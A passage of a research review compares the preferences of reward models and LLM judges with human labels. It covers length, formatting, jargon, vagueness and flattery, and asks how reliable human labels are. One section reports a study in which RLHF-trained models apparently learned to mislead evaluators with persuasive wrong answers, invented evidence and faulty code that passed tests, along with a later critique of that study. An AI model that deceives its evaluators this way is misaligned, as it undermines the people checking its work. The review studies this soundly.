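Skew measures how often a model favours the feature, and the same formula with h in place of m gives the human skew. The miscalibration rate measures how often the model's choice differs from the majority's. Suppose people and a model each choose the longer version in 50 of 100 pairs, so both have a skew of 50%. The miscalibration rate is 0 if they chose it in the same 50 pairs, and 100% if the model chose it in the other 50.

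The reward models contradicted the human majority on an average of 39.4% of pairs across the five features. In the table, the human rate for vagueness and the miscalibration rate for length are estimates from the averages that Bharadwaj and colleagues report.

| Feature | Human skew | Reward models' skew | Reward models' miscalibration rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% | under 44% |
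| Structure | about 90% | 89.5% | 12.6% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% | over 50% |
| Vagueness | roughly 10–25% | about 61% | over 50% |
| Sycophancy | about 50% | slightly lower | 40.6% |

These miscalibration rates can be compared with the disagreement that unrelated choices would produce. If people chose the jargon version 20.9% of the time and a model independently chose it 47.5% of the time, they would differ on 49% of pairs. The reward models did no better than that on jargon. For structure, unrelated choices would differ on only 19% of pairs because people and models both nearly always choose the structured version, so much of their apparent agreement comes from this shared preference. On sycophancy, the reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, but often in different pairs. They differed from people on 40.6% of pairs, while unrelated choices would differ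 on half.

The three LLM judges differed from people most on length and vagueness. They chose vague and flattering versions more often than people did.

### Length

Researchers have long suspected that LLM judges overvalue length. In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 pairs of answers that the same model had written to the same creative prompt. When the word counts differed enough, GPT-4 almost always chose the longer answer. They noted that this did not prove a bias, since the longer answers might have been better.

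Counterfactual pairs are less open to that objection, because the longer version is made by adding words to an existing answer. People chose the longer version in 33.7% of the pairs with a clear majority (30 of 89), while the reward models chose it in 60.1% of pairs. The 95% confidence interval for the human rate is about 25% to 44%, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

In ordinary comparisons, however, the responses people choose tend to be longer. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) analysed about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena and found that chosen responses averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), which used multilingual data, human and LLM evaluators both slightly favoured longer responses, humans slightly more so. The most likely explanation is that extra words often add useful content in ordinary comparisons but are mostly padding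 in counterfactual pairs. People seem to reward the content and penalise the padding. A reward model trained on ordinary comparisons is mainly exposed to the pattern that longer responses win.

The human verdicts on padding are also weak. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3. For length it was 71.9%, so only about 16% of the pairs had a unanimous vote. Three annotators choosing at random between two responses would be unanimous 25% of the time, though the option of calling a tie makes unanimity rarer. Even a model that perfectly predicted the average reader's preference would disagree with the majority of three annotators fairly often on such pairs.

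LLM judges don't all prefer longer answers. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash expand 50 answers from an average of 64 words to 178 without adding new facts. The share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer version, minus the share in which it chose the shorter, was +0.44 for Llama 3.3, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. With 50 pairs, −0.12 is a difference of six choices, so Claude's apparent preference for brevity may be chance. When Soumik instead cut complete answers to about 40% of their length, all five judges chose the complete version in 88 to 100% of pairs, so they could recognise useful length.

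The prompt also affects how much a judge favours longer answers. Soumik also had the judges reason step by step, score each answer on five criteria and compare the pair in both orders. All five then leaned towards the longer version, with Claude at +0.14 and GPT-4o at +0.28. On 400 MT-Bench comparisons, the same procedure raised Claude's agreement with human labels from 58.0% to 69.5%. A prompt can thus improve a judge's overall agreement with people while strengthening its preference for padding. Soumik collected no human votes on the expanded answers, so we can't tell from these scores which judge is closest to people on length.

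### Formatting

People and LLM judges both tend to choose formatted answers, but the strength of people's preference varies a great deal between studies. Zhang and colleagues counted how often formatting appeared in chosen and rejected responses in one large set of human votes and two sets of GPT-4 labels. One GPT-4 set comes from AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares models' answers with reference answers, and the other from UltraFeedback, a dataset widely used for training. Each cell gives the figure for chosen responses, then for rejected ones.

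| Feature | People (Chatbot Arena) | GPT-4 (AlpacaEval) | GPT-4 (UltraFeedback) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of words | 192 / 160 | 325 / 239 | 198 / 175 |
| Contains bold text | 7.6% / 4.5% | 42.8% / 16.8% | 3.2% / 2.6% |
| Contains a list | 38.8% / 31.7% | 61.7% / 50.0% | 34.5% / 27.9% |
| Contains an exclamation mark | 18.5% / 15.8% | 23.3% / 21.8% | 22.5% / 24.0% |
| Contains an emoji | 0.73% / 0.62% | 1.99% / 1.40% | 1.08% / 1.00% |
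| Contains a link | 1.20% / 1.08% | 1.58% / 1.32% | 3.17% / 2.32% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 usually prefers these features more strongly than people do, and the AlpacaEval column supports this for length and bold text. They also conclude that GPT-4 likes emojis and links while people do not. That is too strong, because the responses people chose had slightly more emojis and links than those they rejected. The two GPT-4 columns also differ from each other. In UltraFeedback, the length gap is smaller than in the human votes, and the chosen responses have fewer exclamation marks than the rejected ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because GPT-4 scored UltraFeedback responses on four specific qualities, including truthfulness and helpfulness, instead of giving an overall preference.

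The three datasets also contain different prompts and responses, so the table can't separate the labeller's taste from the quality of the responses. In AlpacaEval, for example, stronger models may use more bold text and win for other reasons. For a cleaner test, Zhang and colleagues took 200 responses containing each feature, removed the feature, and had models compare the two versions. Counting ties as half, GPT-4 Turbo chose the original 89.5% of the time for bold text, 86.8% for emojis, 87.3% for links and 75.8% for lists. People were not asked to compare these versions. Removing a link can also make an answer less useful, so a preference for the original is not always a bias.

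Reward models varied much more. FsfairX chose the version with bold text 95.5% of the time but the version with emojis only 15%. ArmoRM chose bold text 98% of the time and lists about 50%. Even OffsetBias, which its developers had retrained on data meant to remove other biases, chose the version with a list 84% of the time.

Soumik compared how often humans and LLM judges prefer formatted text, using pairs with the same content in plain prose and in markdown, the simple notation that chatbots use for headings, lists and bold text. Two people, one of them Soumik, chose between the versions in 30 pairs, with the markdown displayed as formatting. They chose markdown 57% of the time, and five LLM judges did so at very different rates.

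| Labeller | Chose markdown | Chose prose |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 57% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% | 17% |
| Llama 3.3 | 73% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 40% |

Where a row adds up to less than 100%, the judge called the remaining pairs ties.

The human sample is very small. Soumik left out one person who had picked the first response every time, and the remaining two agreed on only 53% of pairs, so the choice was close to a toss-up for them. The 95% confidence interval for the human rate runs from about 44% to 70%. The rates for the two Gemini models and Claude are well above that interval. Llama called about a quarter of the pairs ties and chose prose only once, so its 73% rate understates its preference. GPT-4o was as evenly divided as the people were.

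The judges' preference for markdown also depends on the subject. On a scale from −1 (always prose) to +1 (always markdown), Claude scored +1.00 on mathematics and 0.00 on creative writing, while GPT-4o scored +0.35 on mathematics and −0.45 on creative writing. Headings and lists can make a technical answer easier to follow, so part of the preference may be reasonable.

A human rate of 57% is hard to reconcile with the 90% for structure in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, but the two tests differed in their edits as well as their labellers. Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o make an answer "more structured", which can also improve the order of its points, whereas Soumik tried to change only the format. People may value good organisation much more than markup.

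### Jargon and vagueness

People preferred plain language. They chose the version with more jargon in 19 of the 91 pairs with a clear majority (20.9%), while the reward models chose it in 47.5%. The questions were short and came from the general public, and specialists might well choose differently on questions from their own field.

The difference may come from the reward models' training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the Skywork collection, which all four models were trained on. When only one response contained jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time, and when only one was structured, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. In ordinary comparisons, technical terms often come with real expertise, so labellers can choose responses with jargon without liking the jargon. The counterfactual pairs separate jargon from expertise, and people then reject the jargon. Across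 all five features, having more of the feature had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices on the counterfactual pairs and +0.36 with the reward models' choices.

The gap was larger still for vagueness, with the reward models choosing the vague version in about 61% of pairs. In one example, the question was how researchers have studied the generation of clarifying questions. The specific answer discussed particular language models and how to fine-tune them. The vague one listed broad headings such as data, technology and applications, with little under any of them. People chose the specific answer, while the reward models chose the vague one. But the vague answer also looks more structured, and reward models strongly favour structure, which may explain some of their apparent preference for vagueness.

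### Flattery

Flattery produced the clearest difference between people and LLM judges. The judges chose the flattering version about 75 to 85% of the time, and people chose it about 50% of the time. The flattery was mild, because Bharadwaj and colleagues had told GPT-4o to validate the user's view and mirror the user's language without overdoing it.

The reward models did not share this preference, and chose the flattering version slightly less often than people did. Zhang and colleagues found a similar difference for an affirmative tone. GPT-4 Turbo chose the affirmative version 88.8% of the time, but the reward models ArmoRM and OffsetBias chose it only about 30% of the time. A bias found in an LLM judge may therefore not hold for a reward model, or vice versa.

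The human figure of 50% may understate how often real users reward flattery. The crowdworkers were reading praise for somebody else's opinion, which GPT-4o or another model had probably invented, and users may like praise more when it is for a view they actually hold.

### Repairing reward models with counterfactual data

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to train the unwanted preferences out of the reward models. For each feature, they took existing comparisons in which neither response had it and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response. They paired this altered response with the original preferred one, so that only the rejected response had the feature. They used 500 to 1,000 such examples per feature, and for structure and jargon added 250 ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena.

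The average miscalibration rate fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the reward models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models, barely changed. The results differ by feature, as these changes in percentage points show.

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration rate | 95% interval for miscalibration |
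|---|---|---|---|
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |

Agreement with people clearly improved only for jargon and vagueness. On length, the reward models chose the longer version much less often after the repair, but they disagreed with the human majority almost as often as before, so they had not learned when people prefer short answers. For structure and sycophancy, the repair pushed the models' skew below the human rate, and miscalibration may have risen slightly. The method teaches a model that a feature is always bad, so it suits features that people nearly always reject. Without human votes on the same pairs, the lower skew would have looked like an improvement for all five features.

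A small amount of training data can make a reward model favor lists and bold text. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on data from which they had removed every response containing a list, and it chose responses with lists 51% of the time. When they mixed in examples in which the list always won, making up 0.7% of the data, the rate rose to 77.5%. The same share of examples favoring bold text raised the rate at which the model chose bold text from 57.5% to 88%.

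### Reading preferences from existing labels

Counterfactual tests cover only the features that researchers thought to test, and each test needs new human votes. Other methods try to infer what labellers rewarded from the many existing labels.

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann et al., 2025) uses an LLM to decide which response in each pair is, for example, more verbose or more formal, and compares these decisions with the preference labels. Its measure, strength, is Cohen's kappa multiplied by the share of pairs in which the LLM could pick one response. Chance agreement is set at 50%, so a strength of 0.38 for verbosity means that in every 100 comparisons, the labeller chose the more verbose response 38 more times than the less verbose one.

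They applied this to MultiPref, where people and GPT-4 Turbo labelled the same 10,000 comparisons, so differences in the responses can't explain differences between the labellers. The table shows the traits on which the labellers differed most. Each human column gives two sets of labels.

| Trait of the chosen response | Human experts | Other annotators | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.30, 0.32 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.38 |
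| More structured | 0.22, 0.23 | 0.25, 0.26 | 0.29 |
| More formal | 0.10, 0.11 | 0.12, 0.13 | 0.17 |
| More bold and italics | 0.16, 0.15 | 0.16, 0.17 | 0.21 |
| More concise | −0.26, −0.27 | −0.31, −0.32 | −0.32 |

People and GPT-4 Turbo rewarded the same traits, but GPT-4 Turbo rewarded them a little more strongly. Findeis and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 Turbo may follow simpler rules than people do. Random errors could also explain the difference. If a labeller flips one label in ten at random, every strength shrinks by a fifth. Random flips at this rate would reduce GPT-4 Turbo's strengths to 0.30 for verbosity, 0.23 for structure and 0.17 for bold and italics, which are very close to the experts' figures. Only the experts' figure for formality is clearly lower than expected, at 0.10 to 0.11 instead of 0.14. The experts may therefore have much the same tastes as GPT-4 Turbo, but make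 more random errors or pay more attention to things that the traits do not capture.

Random errors explain the other annotators' results less well, because they would have weakened all the preferences equally. These annotators rewarded verbosity as much as GPT-4 Turbo did, but formality and bold text less. On these comparisons, GPT-4 Turbo therefore stood out for preferring formal, formatted text, and hardly at all for preferring length. An LLM, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labeled the traits, so any mistakes it made about what counts as formal or structured affect every column.

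This method still depends on a list of traits. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) avoids that by using an algorithm to find the features. It turns each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one response's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to describe each difference using about four features out of 32. An LLM names each feature after reading examples of it, and a check tests whether the name predicts where the feature appears. A logistic regression then estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of being preferred, with length held constant.

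These features recovered about two thirds of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing. They come from correlations, so a feature may predict the label without being the reason for it. Movva and colleagues studied seven datasets, mostly of human labels, and found that people's preferences depend heavily on the setting. In Chatbot Arena, headings, lists and bold text raised a response's win rate by 19 points, and refusing the request lowered it by 31. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered the win rate by 14 points. Jokes raised the win rate on Reddit but lowered it in HH-RLHF.

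Copying human labels is clearly undesirable in the Chatbot Arena case, because many of the refusals that users voted against were correct responses to toxic requests. A reward model trained on these votes scored 8.9% on the safety part of a benchmark where guessing gives 25%. Movva and colleagues then reversed the labels on the 1,000 comparisons where the refusal feature was strongest. Trained on the changed labels, the model scored 46.2% on safety, and its other scores stayed about the same.

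What people say they want doesn't reliably predict what they reward. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that PRISM users' stated priorities matched how they rated responses on broad attributes. But on average, those priorities had almost no relation to the measurable text features meant to represent the same attributes.

### Conflicting principles

Labellers also have to weigh values against each other. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) measured how people, LLMs and reward models do this on two safety datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. It used GPT-4o to decide which of two responses better followed each of 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty". In 15 to 20% of comparisons, at least two principles favoured different responses, and the labeller's choice then shows which principle took priority.

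Buyl and colleagues used these wins to give each principle a priority score, much as chess ratings are calculated from game results, and ranked the principles for each labeller. They calculated the share of principle pairs that a model's ranking and the human ranking put in opposite order. This share, the discrepancy, is 0% for identical rankings and about 50% for unrelated ones.

| Labeller | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF |
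|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 reward model, trained on the dataset | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Mistral reward model, trained on the dataset | 20.5% | 16.1% |
| Most downloaded reward model | 28.4% | 36.3% |
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 25.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.6% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 52.8% | 16.1% |

Reward models trained on a dataset's human labels ranked the principles in much the same order as those labels. The general-purpose LLMs mostly ranked them differently, although standard errors of three to seven points make the smaller gaps uncertain. On HH-RLHF, the human labels gave most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty, while the three LLMs put supporting democracy, respecting human rights and respecting non-Western views near the top.

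The question labellers are asked can matter as much as who they are. PKU-SafeRLHF has separate human labels for overall preference, helpfulness and safety. The rankings from the helpfulness and safety labels differed from the overall ranking by 25.6% and 32.1% respectively, at least as much as GPT-4o's ranking did.

When GPT-4o judged that all the applicable principles favoured the same response, the human labels in HH-RLHF still favoured the other one 28.9% of the time. Buyl and colleagues call such choices arbitrary. GPT-4o made them less than 1% of the time, but it was being compared with its own judgements. Claude made them 9.3% of the time and DeepSeek 15.6%, so both followed GPT-4o's reading of the principles more closely than people did. Because the measure depends on GPT-4o's judgements, these figures can't show whether the human labels contain many mistakes or the three LLMs share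 a reading of the principles that people reject.

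## How reliable human labels are as the reference

Most of the studies so far treat people's choices as the standard and count an LLM judge's disagreements with them as errors, which can make the judge look worse than it is. The annotator may have guessed, lacked the knowledge to spot a mistake, or trusted a wrong answer because it sounded confident. Both labels may also be reasonable, because people want different things from an answer. There is good evidence that all of these happen.

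### Careless and hurried labels

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model a careless annotator as someone who reads some comparisons properly and guesses at random on the rest. They cite reports of more than 20% noise in many preference datasets. A random guess gives the right label half the time, so 20% wrong labels would mean that annotators guessed on 40% of comparisons. The real share is probably lower, because preferences usually have no true label and some of the "noise" will be differences in taste.

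Annotators who guess at random favour neither response, but their guesses move every preference in the human labels towards 50%, as may have happened with the MultiPref experts. If careful readers would choose the longer response 70% of the time and annotators guess on 40% of comparisons, the longer response will be chosen in 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 50% = 62% of the labels. Compared with those labels, a judge that matched the careful readers would seem to have a length bias of eight percentage points.

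Unreliable labels can also be biased in one direction. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on survey research from the 1960s, in which people asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Many had no opinion but answered anyway, and an annotator who has to choose a response may do the same. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing any group would change the result of some close votes, but they found that the inconsistency was systematic, so collecting more labels from the same kind of annotator would not average it out.

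### Confident mistakes

Even attentive annotators miss errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers rate news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A second group checked the same texts for ten types of error. The researchers used a regression to estimate how much each type lowered the overall rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors and misstatements of the source material lowered it much less.

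Inattention does not explain this. Hosking and colleagues mixed in responses that the same models wrote for a different prompt, and crowdworkers rated these lower more than 97% of the time. But the crowdworkers also marked the misplaced responses as less factual and more self-contradictory, although neither depends on the prompt. Their overall impression seems to have influenced their search for specific errors.

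In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to write either cautiously or authoritatively. Crowdworkers checked the responses for errors, and the researchers checked a sample themselves to estimate the true rates. The table shows the share of responses that each group marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
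| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported about three times as many errors in cautious responses as in authoritative ones, but the researchers found about twice as many in authoritative responses as in cautious ones. The researchers checked only about 60 responses for each instruction and knew what the study was testing, so the differences between their error rates for cautious, ordinary and authoritative responses are uncertain. The gap on ordinary responses, where crowdworkers reported an error rate of 4.3% and the researchers 20.3%, is too large to be chance.

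Haste probably contributed. Crowdworkers were supposed to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they typically spent less than three minutes checking a pair of responses for seven kinds of error. That time is inferred from their pay, which was £0.60 per pair and a median of more than £13 an hour.

Overall ratings also rose with assertiveness, with a correlation of 0.68. People may not be rewarding the assertive tone itself, since better responses may also sound more confident. Ratings rose with length too, until the longer responses became repetitive. The task format may also add to the effect of assertiveness. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) notes that choosing between two responses tends to favour the more assertive one, and that rating responses separately preserves more of annotators' individual views.

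People may also reward agreement with their own opinions, which the flattery test in the previous section did not measure. Hosking and colleagues cite research that found training models on human preferences can sacrifice truthfulness for agreement with the user.

### Persuasive wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared people's judgements with known answers. Thirty-five freelancers checked a model's answers to questions about long passages. Each freelancer saw the passage, two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. Ten computing and electronics students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests. Participants earned more for correct decisions. Both groups judged outputs from before and after RLHF without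 knowing which was which.

| Task and reward | Human error rate, before → after RLHF | Wrong outputs people accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Passages, reward model trained for this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

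RLHF barely changed how often the outputs were correct, but people approved them 6 to 14 percentage points more often. After training, the model's wrong answers came with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Its faulty programs were harder to read and could pass all of the three to five tests that a student wrote. Students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds against 540), so they were not trying less hard.

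Later work casts serious doubt on the role of RLHF in these results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that the reward models for the passage task were not given the passages, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The model in training received only the start of each passage. In about 86 to 88% of cases, this did not contain enough information to answer the question, so the model had little to learn except persuasion. Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information by design, although their paper does not mention this.

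Chandna and colleagues reran the version that used Chatbot Arena votes, with full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%; in the original, it had stayed at about 50%. Although they did not repeat the human part or rerun the other two versions, their result makes the original figures poor evidence of how much ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead.

These results are still useful evidence about the annotators, since the freelancers' mistakes were real however the model came to write its arguments. Even before RLHF, the freelancers were wrong on 41 to 43% of answers, when guessing would give 50%. They had three minutes, and the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), which most people need around a quarter of an hour to read. The correct answers came from three to five people who had read the passages without a time limit, so the problem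 was mainly the conditions of the task.

### Differences in taste

Giving annotators more time would not settle disagreements about taste. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets with several human labels for each comparison. They set aside pairs on which everyone called a tie or had only a slight preference. Annotators disagreed about the better response in 39% of all MultiPref pairs and 24% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. Some annotators strongly preferred one response while others strongly preferred the other in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

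The researchers then read a sample of these disagreements and recorded the likely reasons, of which a pair could have several.

| Reason for disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

One user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response discussed the considerations in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. An annotator could reasonably prefer either. Classifying the reasons for annotators' disagreements also takes judgement, and the three researchers who did it agreed only moderately, with kappas of about 0.6. Even so, errors in the responses explain a minority of the disagreements.

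A small panel can also miss the majority preference when people's tastes differ, as with the padded answers in the previous section. If 60% of people prefer one response, the majority vote of three randomly chosen people will match that preference only 65% of the time (0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4), so even a judge that always picks the response most people prefer would disagree with the panel on 35% of such pairs.

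Dataset developers sometimes remove the pairs that annotators disagreed about most, as Nvidia did in the public version of HelpSteer2. This makes the labels more reliable, but it hides how often people disagree.

A judge can still be at fault on pairs that divide people if it picks a winner when the choice is a matter of taste. The LLM judge in this study could declare a tie, but it picked a winner in 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs on which people disagreed, about as often as when they agreed (73.1%). When people disagreed and one response complied with a request while the other refused, the judge chose the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%.

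### Which people supply the labels

Human labels also depend on who gives them. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) had an LLM propose principles that might explain people's choices, such as "select the response that provides a numbered list format". GPT-4o-mini then applied each principle to thousands of comparisons, skipping those where the principle was not relevant. The table shows how often its choice matched the person's.

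| Select the response that… | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| emphasises neutrality over providing information | 40.8% | 58.0% |
| presents a definitive stance without nuance | 57.1% | 49.1% |
| is overly lengthy and lacks brevity | 57.1% | 57.7% |
| is overly general and vague | 26.8% | 26.1% |

Arena voters tended to reject the neutral response, while PRISM participants tended to choose it. The two groups barely differed on length and vagueness. The neutrality principle applied to about 520 Arena comparisons and 3,460 PRISM ones, so chance cannot explain the 17-point gap, but the topics might. PRISM participants discussed values and controversial subjects, on which many people would want a balanced answer, so the gap does not show that the two groups would disagree about the same responses. The method also finds only correlations, and people in both groups may have had other reasons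 for their choices.

Findeis and colleagues later found more differences of this kind with Feedback Forensics, the tool that measured the traits people reward in MultiPref. PRISM participants and MultiPref annotators favoured more polite responses, while arena voters did not. Arena voters also showed little or no preference for responses that were less harmful or that raised ethical considerations. A judge that favours polite, cautious responses would therefore look biased when compared with arena votes, but might look well calibrated when compared with PRISM.

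Comparisons between groups of people are cleaner when both groups label the same responses. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) reports that two crowdworkers and two domain experts judged each pair in MultiPref. The trait scores in the previous section showed that the experts rewarded length somewhat less than the other annotators did. A judge that prefers long answers will therefore look more biased when compared with the experts' labels than with the crowdworkers'.

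### When experts disagree

Experts can catch errors that crowdworkers miss, but they don't always agree on what a good response is. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 responses by four language models to invented messages about mental health. After spending 90 minutes practising with the scoring guide and discussing their differences, they rated eight qualities, including empathy, correctness and potential harm, on five-point scales.

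The reliability of a single psychiatrist's ratings, measured by the intraclass correlation, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight qualities. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between responses rather than from the raters or error. A common rule of thumb treats anything below 0.40 as poor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised the reliability to between 0.22 and 0.56. The psychiatrists disagreed more about responses on suicide and self-harm than about those on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

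Reliability was lowest for ratings of how clearly a response conveyed the chatbot's limits. One psychiatrist gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses. Another gave a 4 to 170 of the 360, including 163 that the first had given a 2. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist said a high score required the chatbot to state outright that it was an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the response did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Both applied a clear standard, but the average of their scores would reflect neither standard.

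These figures somewhat overstate how much the psychiatrists would disagree when choosing between two responses. The intraclass correlation used here counts a constant difference in strictness as disagreement, but a strict and a lenient rater may still prefer the same response. On chatbot limits, though, the stricter psychiatrist would have called most pairs a tie. Three raters are also too few to estimate how much psychiatrists in general would disagree.

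More specific criteria can produce much better agreement. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) used criteria that clinical psychologists and psychiatrists had helped write for responses to users with symptoms of psychosis. Non-specialist human raters reached substantial agreement using these criteria. But the clinicians had already decided what counted as a safe response, the kind of question on which the three psychiatrists disagreed.

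Consistent labels can also hide different readings of the question. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. An annotator who always reads it the same way will pass a consistency test, even if the developer meant something else.

### Choosing the target

Human labels contain errors, but an LLM judge that disagrees with them may still be wrong. Suppose every comparison has a correct answer, people find it 80% of the time, and a judge agrees with people 80% of the time. The judge is always right if it disagrees with people only where they are wrong, but it is right only 60% of the time if it disagrees only where they are right, because it then repeats all their mistakes and adds as many of its own. The agreement rate is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires evidence from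 outside the two sets of labels.

An LLM judge does not resolve disagreements among experts either. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) compared four LLM judges with human experts on mental-health responses. On safety and relevance, the intraclass correlation for absolute agreement was 0.12 to 0.28, about as low as among the three psychiatrists. A single judge would give more uniform labels, but only because it applies one reading of a contested standard.

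When human annotators agree closely, a gap between the judge's labels and theirs is more likely to come from the judge's errors. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a review of how researchers evaluate AI agents, cites a test in which two human annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.84, while a GPT-4o-mini judge reached 0.57 against human labels. Random annotator mistakes cannot explain much of this difference, because they would also have lowered the agreement between the two annotators.

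Whether a human label is wrong also depends on what the developer wants to measure. Suppose a user prefers a confident answer that contains a factual error. The label correctly records what the user liked, so a judge that picks the accurate answer has mispredicted the user's preference. But if the developer wants to measure factual accuracy, the label is wrong, and collecting more labels from people who missed the error would not correct it. Program tests, reliable sources or readers with enough time to check the answers would be a better reference for accuracy.

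If the labels are meant to measure user preference, they should record a taste for length or flattery, even if the developer decides not to train on it. They should also come from the people who will use the system. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) collected such labels from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who were told to follow their own opinion instead of a rubric. A judge with a detailed rubric measures something different, so some disagreement with these labels is expected.

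If the target is expert judgement, someone has to choose the standard before the labelling starts. In the psychiatrists' case, a developer would have to decide whether a chatbot must always say that it is an AI. Averaging the scores or letting an LLM judge decide hides that choice.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that when an audit measures how much a reward model relies on a feature, the result also depends on who labels the responses. A reward model that favours confident answers could pass an audit based on hurried crowdworkers' votes and fail one based on checked facts.

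## Reward models trained on human labels and on LLM labels

Developers who switch from human to LLM labels usually change other things too. LLM labels are cheaper, so developers can afford many more of them, and they often have a model write the prompts and responses as well. Few experiments change only the labels. In the best-known one, policies trained with LLM labels did at least as well as those trained with human labels. A recent comparison at equal cost also favours LLM labels at small budgets, but an LLM judge scored the results, and its scores may be biased towards policies trained on LLM labels.

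### The same comparisons with different labels

In 2023 Lee and colleagues had PaLM 2 Large, a Google model, relabel three sets of human-labelled comparisons, covering summaries of Reddit posts, helpful replies and harmless replies. For each task they trained one reward model on the human labels and one on the same number of LLM labels, then trained a much smaller PaLM 2 model against each. At their estimates of $0.67 per human label and $0.06 per LLM label, the 92,000 summary comparisons would cost about $62,000 to label with people and $5,500 with the LLM.

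Three human raters ranked the final policies' responses to each prompt or, for the harmlessness task, marked each response as harmless or harmful.

| Task | Measure | RLAIF policy | RLHF policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Preferred to the starting model's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful replies | Preferred to the starting model's | 63% | 64% |
| Harmless replies | Rated harmless | 88% | 76% |

Only the difference in harmlessness is statistically significant. When raters compared the two policies directly, they chose the RLAIF policy's summary 50% of the time and its helpful reply 52% of the time.

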